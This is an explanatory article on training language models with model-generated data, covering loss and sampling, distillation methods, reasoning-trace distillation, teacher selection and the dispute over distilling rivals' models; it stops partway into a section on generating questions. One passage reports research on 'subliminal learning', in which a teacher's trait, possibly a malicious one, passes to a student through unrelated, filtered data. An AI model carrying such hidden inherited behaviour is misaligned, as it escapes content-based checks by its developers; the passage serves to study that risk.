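# Training language models on model-generated data: distillation, extraction, evolution, and the risk of degradation over repeated rounds

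## What model-generated training data is and how a model learns from it

Model-generated training data, or synthetic data, is text that a language model wrote, rewrote or restructured and that developers then use to train the same model or another one. Real data is text from other sources, mostly written by people. The practice is older than chatbots. Translation researchers have long used a translation system to translate target-language text back into the source language, then trained on the resulting sentence pairs. Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu (2025) count this technique among the early forms of synthetic text data in *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models*. Models now write whole training sets. The best-known danger is model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output over several rounds. In each round, developers train a model, sample text from it and train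 the next model on that text.

One example of a training item is a short exchange on a travel forum. Someone asks how long a 300 km trip takes at 60 km/h with a half-hour stop, and the reply says 5.5 hours, which is 300 / 60 = 5 hours of driving plus half an hour for the stop. The question has one right answer, which a short program can check, and it is tempting to forget the stop and answer 5 hours. The question is also very easy, and the page around it is full of greetings, signatures and unrelated replies.

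### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Their running example is the phrase "so long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

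$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

where $u_w$ is the score of word $w$. For "all" this gives 3.32 / 7.49 = 0.44, and the other three words get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

During training, the model predicts the next token at each position in real or synthetic text. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 when "all" comes next and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 when "that" does. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Over many occurrences of the same context, the average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text, so a word that follows a phrase 60 times in 100 should get a probability of 0.6.

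Training raises the probability of the text it is given, whether or not that text is true. Suppose a model reads the travel question and gives a probability of 0.6 to "5" and 0.3 to "5.5" (counting each number as one token). The loss on the forum's answer, "5.5", is −ln 0.3 = 1.20, and training that raises its probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11. If a model had written the reply and incorrectly put "5 hours", the same training would have raised the probability of the wrong answer, and the loss would still have fallen.

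Perplexity restates the average loss as a more readable number. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1, \dots, w_n)^{-1/n}$$

which equals $e$ raised to the average loss per token. Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. If the last probability drops to 1/128, the perplexity doubles to 8: a single badly predicted token can weigh heavily in a short text. Lower is better, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that the comparison is only fair between models that split text into tokens in the same way. A low perplexity can also mean that the text itself is bland, which matters when the text came from a model in the first place.

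### Producing text: sampling, temperature and beam search

A model generates text by picking a next token from its probability distribution, adding it to the context and repeating. How it picks tokens affects the resulting dataset. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which produces generic and often repetitive text. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes picks from the tail, the many improbable tokens in the distribution. Each one is rarely picked, but together they turn up often enough to spoil sentences.

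Temperature is the usual compromise. The system divides every logit by a number τ before applying softmax. Values below 1 favour the likely words, and values above 1 spread the choice. For the four-word example the probabilities come out as follows:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
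| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Suppose the model continues the phrase 10,000 times and a second model is trained on the result. At temperature 1, the word "that" appears about 800 times. At temperature 0.5, it appears about 200 times, and a second model that fits this data perfectly gives the word a probability of 0.02. The second model can't learn from the sampled text that the original probability was about 0.08, four times as high. Developers often accept this loss on purpose, because the unlikely continuations include mistakes as well as rare facts.

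Beam search extends several partial sentences at each step and keeps the few most probable, whereas greedy decoding keeps only one. Suppose a reply to the travel question can begin with "The" (0.5) or "It" (0.4), and that the most likely next word is "trip" after "The" (0.4) and "takes" after "It" (0.9). Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces "The trip", with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of width two keeps both openings and finds "It takes", with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search suits translation, where the input tightly constrains the output. For building varied training data, it has the same drawback as a low temperature, because it searches for the most probable text.

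### The stages of training

Developers train large models in stages, and they now use synthetic data in every stage. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Synthetic text for this stage has to be produced in large quantities. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) released FinePhrase, a synthetic dataset of 486 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) pretrained a 600-million-parameter model only on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

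Mid-training comes next. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage between pre-training and post-training. The model still predicts the next token, but on a selected blend of good general text, question-answer pairs, instructions, mathematics and code, typically while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls. The general text is meant to keep the model from losing its broad abilities while it gains specific ones. The survey acknowledges that laboratories use the term loosely. One uses it to mean adding multilingual and long documents, and another uses it to mean a schedule of learning rates and data mixes.

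Mid-training is well suited to synthetic data because it requires billions of tokens in formats that are scarce on the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained at this stage on a mix of 100 billion tokens. Six sources under headings marked as synthetic account for about 31 billion of them, including 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics and 13.9 billion of question-answer pairs. A different team reused this mix, with a few subsets enlarged, for the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), so any flaw in the synthetic data could affect at least two models.

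Fine-tuning, or post-training, covers everything after that. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with responses, and only the response counts towards the loss. In the travel exchange, the model would learn to predict the tokens of "5.5 hours" with the question as context, whereas in pretraining it would have to predict the question too. In preference alignment, the model learns to favour the better of two responses. Models can supply both the responses and the ranking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Zephyr, a small model for which strong teacher models did both. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and earns a reward for each answer that a program can confirm, so developers most need questions with reliable answers.

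The boundaries between training stages are becoming less distinct. Li and Golovneva (2026), at Meta's FAIR laboratory, used a post-trained model to rewrite data for pretraining and mid-training and to judge the new model's outputs during those stages. They wanted the new model to learn safety, factuality and reasoning earlier, since patterns learned in the early stages strongly shape a model.

### Why developers use it

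The most common reason given for training on model-generated data is that good human text is scarce. Under the scaling law that Jurafsky and Martin give, the best number of training tokens grows with the square root of the computing budget, so four times the computation calls for twice the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models*, warned that training sets were growing much faster than the supply of good text. Repeating the same text is a poor substitute for new text. In an experiment from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), researchers trained a model of 400 million parameters repeatedly on only 0.4 billion tokens of human text until it stopped improving, after 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly fourteen passes. It averaged 43.6% across nine benchmarks, while the same model trained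 on fresh text throughout reached 48.4%. Synthetic data is an attempt to recover some of that gap. The experiment used a small model under an artificially tight limit, so the size of the gap will not carry over to a frontier model.

The other attraction, arguably the more durable one, is control over format and difficulty. A developer can ask for ten thousand travel problems with exactly one stop, or at a twelve-year-old's reading level, whereas web text is limited to what people happened to post. However, *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model given a plain request for data tends to return near-repeats even at a high temperature, and that the common remedy is to vary the request by topic, length or style. For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, the model had to use three random words from a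 list of 1,500 in each story.

Generating training data can be much cheaper than having people label it, but the data may be less useful. Nadăs and colleagues reproduce figures for GPT-3, now an old model, on a task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. People needed about 1,000 minutes and $221 to $300 to label 3,000 sentences, while GPT-3 produced 3,000 examples in 46 minutes for $14.37. But a classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 examples reached 76% accuracy, against 88% with the 3,000 human-labelled ones. Later results with GPT-3.5 suggest that generated data helps more when there are few real examples. Adding 100 generated examples to 100 real ones raised scores by 3 to 26 points across several tasks, while with 1,000 real examples the gain was under 5 points and sometimes nothing. Generation has also become much cheaper since, and FinePhrase reports costs up to 30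 times below those of previous methods.

### Distillation, extraction and evolution

Tu and colleagues sort the methods that rely on language models into three families, and the travel exchange shows how they differ.

In distillation, a strong model generates data directly from prompts that developers design, or developers use it to train a smaller model that generates the data. A developer might ask the strong model, the teacher, to write a full worked solution to the travel question and then train a smaller model, the student, on that solution. The content depends on what the teacher knows, so developers usually filter it. Tu and colleagues also count rewriting noisy web pages into cleaner prose or question-answer form as distillation.

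In extraction, a model pulls out question-answer pairs or other structured items that already exist in documents, and a refining step follows. The model would take the question and reply from the forum page and discard the signatures, rather than invent a trip. Any mistakes the person on the forum made would be copied too.

Evolution starts from existing examples and has a model repeatedly transform them into new, usually harder ones. It is most often used in mathematics. For example, a problem about a trip, with an answer of 5.5 hours, might gain a second leg at another speed. The old answer is then wrong, so the method needs a new answer and a verifier, which is the program, answer key, scoring model or person used to decide whether an item is good enough to keep.

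Two of these names invite confusion. Distillation also has a narrower meaning, in which the student trains directly against the teacher's probabilities. The general form of the cross-entropy loss covers both cases:

$$L = -\sum_w y(w) \log \hat{y}(w)$$

$\hat{y}$ is the student's distribution. When the student trains on text, $y$ is 1 for the word that occurred and 0 for every other word. When it trains to match the teacher's probabilities, $y$ is the teacher's whole distribution, so after "so long and thanks for" the student receives all four numbers, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, instead of one sampled word. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, not just its text.

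"Extraction" has a different meaning in computer security, where "model extraction" means copying a model by querying its public interface. This is closer to distillation, since the copy learns from the original's outputs. Jurafsky and Martin use "extract" for an attacker recovering a name or a phone number from a model's training text. In Tu and colleagues' sense, the raw material is a collection of documents, and the model is only the tool that searches them.

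Other surveys divide the field differently. Wang and colleagues separate augmentation, which modifies existing data, from synthesis, which creates new data, and split synthesis by the kind of model that generates the data. Long and colleagues follow the workflow from generation through curation to evaluation. The overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the data three ways by how they are produced, with a separate class for models that debate or play against each other. The same method can therefore have different labels. Evol-Instruct, which makes instructions more complex over several passes, fits the definition of evolution, yet Wang and colleagues classify it as distillation from a general model. They class the rewriting of web pages as self-improvement, while Tu and colleagues call it distillation. When judging a dataset, it is more useful to know who or what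 wrote the questions, and who or what wrote the answers, than to know which category the dataset belongs to.

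## Training a student model on a teacher's answers

Distillation usually starts from a fixed set of questions, say ten thousand travel problems like the one about the 300 km trip. The teacher writes one or more answers to each question. The developer discards the answers that fail a check, fine-tunes the student on the remaining question-answer pairs, and tests it on problems that were not in the training set.

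Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, an open project to build training data for reasoning, ran more than a thousand experiments on the steps of this procedure. For each experiment they produced 31,600 question-answer pairs, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They removed training questions that closely resembled the test questions. They also held back four more benchmarks until the experiments were over, because choosing the best of many variants by their scores on eight tests partly fits the choice to those tests. They found that drawing several answers to each question can enlarge a dataset at least sixteenfold, and that the larger sets gave significantly better students, which is useful when good questions are scarce.

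The student can train on the teacher's probabilities, on the teacher's text, or on its own text with the teacher scoring it. Each method needs a different loss and a different kind of access to the teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that a trained classifier holds much of its knowledge in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, it is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The label "BMW" alone leaves out this information, so they trained the small network on all the probabilities the large one produced.

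Some of these probabilities are too small to affect the loss. A handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. Raising the temperature brings them back into view, because dividing the scores by $T$ takes the $T$-th root of every ratio between two probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the 3 has half the probability of the 2, and the 7 a little over a third. With $q$ for the teacher's distribution, $p$ for the student's and $w^*$ for the correct answer, the loss is

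$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_w q^{(T)}(w)\log p^{(T)}(w)\Big) - \alpha \log p(w^*)$$

The superscript $(T)$ marks probabilities computed at the raised temperature. The second term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer, and Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results when they gave it a considerably lower weight than the first. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, or 400 at a temperature of 20.

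On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected one number, the offset in the score for "3", the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on pictures of other digits.

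A language model makes this kind of classification at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. Storing the full distribution for each position takes a lot of space, so Lambert and Luccioni saved only the 100 highest scores at each position (*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, 2026). The method also requires access to the teacher's scores and a vocabulary that both models share. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives these two requirements as the reasons many developers now train on the teacher's text instead.

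### Training on the teacher's text

Matching the next word at each position does not guarantee that the student will write the sentences its teacher would write. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation, and they wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete translations. For a source sentence $s$ and possible translations $t$, that loss is

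$$L = -\sum_t q(t \mid s)\log p(t \mid s) \approx -\log p(\hat{y} \mid s)$$

The sum runs over every possible sentence, which no computer can enumerate. They replaced it with a single sentence, $\hat{y}$, the best translation that beam search could find using the teacher. The method has three steps: train a teacher, use it with beam search to translate the training set, and train the student on those translations instead of the original ones, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

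The approximation looks crude, since in translation between German and English the teacher gave the sentence found by Kim and Rush's search an average probability of only 1.3%. The best student still ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. With greedy decoding, it scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations) than the same model trained without distillation. They also tried keeping the teacher's candidate closest to the human translation, an early form of filtering against an answer key.

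Most questions have many more good answers than a sentence has good translations, so sampling suits them better. Sampling also has a firmer justification. *On-Policy Distillation*, a write-up from the American AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the student has the same objective as if it matched the teacher's probabilities directly. A single sample is a noisy estimate, which may be one reason several answers per question helped Guha and colleagues. The estimate is unbiased only at a temperature of 1, since a lower temperature leaves out some of the teacher's less likely answers.

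### What forward and reverse KL reward

The losses so far measure the distance between teacher and student in one direction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes the direction explicit:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

This is the forward KL, because the teacher's distribution $q$ comes first. It equals the cross-entropy loss minus a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which weights each word by the student's probability. Both are zero when the two distributions agree. They differ when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly.

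Take the travel question, and suppose the next token after "The trip takes" can be "5.5" (hours), "330" (minutes) or the mistaken "5". The teacher divides nearly all its probability between the two correct answers. One student spreads its probability widely, and the other concentrates on a single answer:

| | "5.5" | "330" | "5" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
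| Spread-out student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Concentrated student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, even though that student gives the wrong answer 40% of the time. The concentrated student gives "330" a probability of only 0.02, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49 / 0.02) = 1.57 to its forward KL. The spread-out student's extra probability on "5" has little effect, because the teacher gives that word so little probability. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student. The spread-out student's probability of 0.40 on "5", where the teacher's is 0.02, adds 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.02) = 1.20 to its reverse KL. The concentrated student's low probability on "330", a correct answer, has almost no effect.

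Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, describe the same trade-off in real models. A student trained to cover everything the teacher might write can give probability to text the teacher would not write, including hallucinations, while reverse KL produces better text with less variety. They found that the best choice depends on the task. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL because keeping to the teacher's main modes makes text more correct. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent methods increasingly favour reverse KL because it performs better, but shows that the loss can stay low while the student matches the teacher poorly on all the less likely words, which matters if the student will be the next teacher.

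### On-policy distillation: the student writes and the teacher scores

A student trained on finished answers has examples only of situations that came up in its teacher's solutions. If it begins its own solution to the travel problem with "300 / 60 = 6", the training set has no example of how to recover, because no teacher's solution contains that line. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, relate this to an older result from imitation learning that, in the worst case, the harm from small copying errors grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the harm.

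On-policy distillation changes who writes the training text. The student answers the question, the teacher reads that answer and computes how probable each token was in its place, and the student then moves towards the teacher's preferences at every position. For a question $x$ and a student's answer $y$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_n D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\; p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\Big]$$

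where $y_{<n}$ is the answer up to token $n$ and $D$ is either direction of KL. The direction and the source of the text are separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues also let a setting decide which share of the training text comes from the student and which from a fixed dataset, and they started from students that could already produce adequate answers.

The common version that takes the least compute uses only the token that the student picked. The penalty is the logarithm of the student's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the teacher's. When the spread-out student in the table picks "5", the penalty is ln(0.40 / 0.02) = 3.00. When it picks either correct answer, the value is ln(0.30 / 0.49) = −0.49, which is a reward. The average of these values, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.90, the reverse KL in the table. Song and Zheng point out that a penalty on "5" contains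 no information about what to write instead. The probability taken from "5" goes to the other words roughly in proportion to what the student already gave them, so a good answer that the student gave almost no probability gains little. Comparing the full distributions, or the top few words of each, avoids this problem but takes more compute.

Thinking Machines illustrates the scoring with a question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan, which a small student model treats as arithmetic. The teacher, which answers correctly, gives low scores to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text. The method can therefore locate an error more precisely than a reward for the final result. However, the teacher's score for each token depends on the text before it and does not measure whether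 the final answer is correct.

On-policy distillation also takes less computation than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives one reward per attempt, whereas the teacher gives a signal for every token, and it only has to read the student's text once instead of writing its own. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, for a student that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of GPU time, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. In its own test, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to take a student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated, by extending a trend line, that ordinary training on the teacher's text would have needed about 2 million. On-policy distillation used about one-ninth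 as much computation if the teacher's text already existed, and about one-thirtieth as much if that text had to be generated.

### Distilling reasoning traces

Since 2025, the most influential use of teacher-written text has been to train students to copy a teacher's reasoning. A reasoning model writes a long passage of working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model to do this by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its answers grew longer. Its working was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added further stages of training before using the final model as a teacher.

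DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models, with 1.5 billion parameters or more, on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of that teacher. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students outperformed small models it had trained directly by reinforcement learning. This may be because a small model rarely finds a correct solution by itself, so it rarely earns a reward, whereas a teacher's solution gives it something to learn from at every token.

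Guha and colleagues did the same with public data, over several versions. All the students in the table have about 7 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions.

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B (DeepSeek) | 800,000 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 33.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
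| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last two rows differ by only a fifth in data size but by almost 15 points on AIME 2025, so most of that gain came from the recipe. The comparison with DeepSeek's student needs care because Thinking Machines reports 55.5% on AIME 2024 for the same model. The exam has 30 problems, so a difference of four points is little more than one problem. OpenThinker3-7B's lead of 15 to 20 points over DeepSeek's student on the other two tests is too large to explain that way. Stronger teachers have since raised small students' scores further. Thinking Machines lists 86% on AIME 2024 for an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on answers from a later version of R1.

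In 2026 the laboratories also found new uses for the technique. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes how several of them use reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, code or agent tasks, and then merge the specialists into one student by on-policy distillation. They train the specialists separately because skills from one stage of reinforcement learning tend to degrade during the next. DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, as was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than ten teachers. The specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. The code editor company Cursor uses a single model as both teacher and student. The model sees a hint about the desired behaviour when acting as the teacher, and as the student it learns to behave the same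 way without the hint.

### Choosing a teacher

The highest-scoring model available is often not the best teacher. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmarks they wanted the student to do well on, but taught the student better. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which researchers held the student's size and the amount of training data fixed and improved only the teacher. The student got better at first and then worse. Giving the student more training data changed which teacher was best, which suggests that the limit is partly how much the student can absorb.

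Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, turned this into a rule for choosing a teacher question by question. They score each candidate answer $y$ as

$$r(y) = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{quality}}(y) + \alpha\,r_{\text{learnability}}(y)$$

Learnability is the average log-probability that the student already gives to the answer's tokens. If the student gives every token a probability of 0.5, learnability is −0.69, and at 0.05 it is −3.00. Trivial answers score high on learnability, so the quality term, which comes from a scoring model or an answer key, is needed to exclude them. Quality proved more important than learnability.

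Collecting answers from every teacher would be expensive: 100,000 questions and 20 teachers make 2 million answers. They instead collected answers from all the teachers for 2,500 questions and trained a small model to predict which teacher suits each remaining question. It sent more than 95% of the questions to smaller teachers. For three students from the Qwen2.5 family, the table gives the average score over six benchmarks:

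| Student's size | Strongest teacher for everything | Teacher chosen per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 28.5 | 34.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 46.8 | 50.6 |
| 3 billion | 55.4 | 58.1 |

The advantage shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.7 as the student grows, which is consistent with the strongest teacher's answers being too hard for the smallest students. All the students are small, however, so the same gap may not exist for a 30-billion-parameter student.

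On-policy distillation is more sensitive still, because the student learns from the teacher's evaluation of text the student wrote. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that it succeeds under two conditions. The teacher and student should reason in similar ways, which the researchers measure by how many of their most probable next words overlap. The teacher must also have abilities that the student's own training did not already supply. A bigger model from the same training pipeline often fails the second condition.

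In their clearest experiment, they took a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had improved and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, the student's score still fell almost as far. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, reports a similar loss. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7 on AIME 2024 and dropped to about 50 after on-policy distillation from a smaller teacher that scored 51.3. The laboratory avoided the loss by transferring only the change that reinforcement learning had made in the small teacher. Li and colleagues fixed failing runs by training the student on the teacher's text before starting on-policy distillation.

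For students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Lambert and Luccioni compared ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset's original answers with training on replacements that a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote. They measured the electricity each method used, including the teacher's share. Quality here means the average share of the teacher's benchmark scores that the student reached.

| Student's size | Original answers: energy and quality | Teacher's answers: energy and quality |
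|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.0 kWh, 0.69 | 16.7 kWh, 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, 0.90 | 28.3 kWh, 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, 0.99 | 40.7 kWh, 0.85 |

For the two larger students, training on the teacher's answers took more energy and gave worse results than training on the original answers. The original answers were evidently good, but a developer who has only questions has no such answers to use. Other students can also reuse the teacher's answers, so the extra 6 to 10 kWh falls to 1 or 2 kWh per student when five students share them. The safest way to choose a teacher is to run a trial like those of Guha and colleagues, fine-tuning the actual student on tens of thousands of answers from each candidate and comparing the results on a test that was not used to build the data.

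Another option is to keep the teacher and change what it teaches. A method by He and colleagues divides a subject into small topics and computes the gap between teacher and student on each one, as a fraction of the teacher's score. If the teacher solves 80% of problems on a topic and the student 50%, the gap is 30 / 80 = 0.375. This is above their threshold of 0.3, so the topic becomes a candidate for new data. The student must reach 90% of the teacher's level on one group of topics before it starts the next. A student with less than a tenth of the teacher's parameters reached 94.7% of the teacher's performance on DollyEval, a test of following instructions.

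### Imitating style without ability

A student model trained on a teacher's text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy, according to Thinking Machines' summary of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023). Song and Zheng also conclude from the paper that a student can closely imitate a teacher's answers and still be less competent than the teacher.

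To see this in the loss, suppose a reply to the travel question has 20 tokens, of which 19 are phrasing and one is the number. Before training, the loss is 1.5 on each phrasing token and 3.0 on the number. Training reduces these to 0.1 and 2.5. The average loss falls from 1.58 to 0.22, but the student still gives the correct number a probability of only 0.08. A reader who judges the reply by its tone might think the student had caught up with its teacher.

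Results from training on reasoning traces are the best evidence against this warning. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so a student cannot score 69% on AIME 2024 through fluent style alone. A trace also includes the intermediate steps, which give the student many more relevant tokens to learn from than a short reply does. Imitation can therefore transfer ability, at least in subjects where the student already has the necessary knowledge and needs to learn how to use it.

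Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well. OpenThinker3-7B beat DeepSeek's student by wide margins in mathematics and science, but on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very specialised knowledge, it scored 10.2% while DeepSeek's scored 12.4%. At such low scores the difference may be chance, but OpenThinker3-7B's 1.2 million training examples clearly did not help much. Thinking Machines ran into the same problem when it built an assistant for its own internal documents. A model that has never seen those documents gives the relevant words almost no probability, so it hardly ever writes them, and a teacher that only scores the student's writing has almost nothing to reinforce. The company first trained the model on the documents, then used on-policy distillation to restore the conversational skills that this training had damaged.

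### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its developer never meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Xie and Hu (2026) describe the experiment in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Cloud's team created a teacher by giving a reference model a preference for owls, through fine-tuning or prompting. The teacher then generated data with no meaningful connection to owls. The team filtered this data for the right format and fine-tuned the original reference model on it. The resulting student also preferred owls. The effect appeared with both text and images, and with code and written-out reasoning as the training data.

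The effect did not occur when the teacher and the student came from different reference models. This is strong evidence that the data did not contain hints about owls that a reader could in principle find, because a different model should have been able to learn from those too. The signal seems to lie in small statistical patterns that affect only a model with the same starting weights. Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s is loosely similar, because there too the teacher's outputs carried information about something absent from the training examples.

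Xie and Hu warn that a student could inherit malicious behaviour from a teacher in the same way as the owl trait, and that filtering out examples by their meaning would not prevent it. Checking the teacher's behaviour is therefore as necessary as checking its data. Using a teacher from a different family should also reduce the risk, but it may make distillation less effective. Li and colleagues found that on-policy distillation works best between models that reason alike, and the laboratories that merge specialists into one model use teachers with the same base as the student, which is the condition under which traits passed between models. The experiments on trait transfer covered a single round of distillation, and Xie and Hu leave open whether traits would persist over several.

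### The dispute over copying rivals' models

A student can learn from text alone, so a company can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model without having that model's weights. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) describes distillation as a common practice that is not in itself illegal. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Distilling another laboratory's model can therefore breach a contract, even though distilling one's own, as DeepSeek did with R1, is ordinary engineering.

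On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

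The published experiments support parts of both accounts. A few hundred thousand answers from a strong teacher were enough to turn ordinary small models into capable reasoners, so access to a rival's answers could save a developer a great deal of work. But in its report on R1, DeepSeek describes a large rise in reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with no teacher's reasoning to copy at that stage. The method that Qwen found both cheaper and better than further reinforcement learning needs the teacher's probability for each word the student writes, which the text of an answer doesn't include.

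## Generating new questions and rewriting web text

Distillation starts from a set of questions, and a developer may not have enough good ones. The teacher model can write the questions too, and many fine-tuning datasets began this way. Pretraining needs billions of tokens, so for that developers more often ask a model to rewrite existing web pages. Both methods prompt a model millions of times, and the outputs tend to be similar.

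### Why a model repeats itself

Every response to the same prompt is a sample from the same distribution, and that distribution is usually uneven. Suppose a model asked for "a travel problem" writes about a car 70% of the time and about a ferry 0.1% of the time. After 10,000 requests, the developer has about 7,000 car problems and 10 ferry problems. Another 10,000 requests would roughly double both numbers and leave the proportions about the same.

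Varying the prompt changes these proportions. If $c$ is the part that varies, such as a topic, an example or a web page, the distribution of the generated text $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_c r(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

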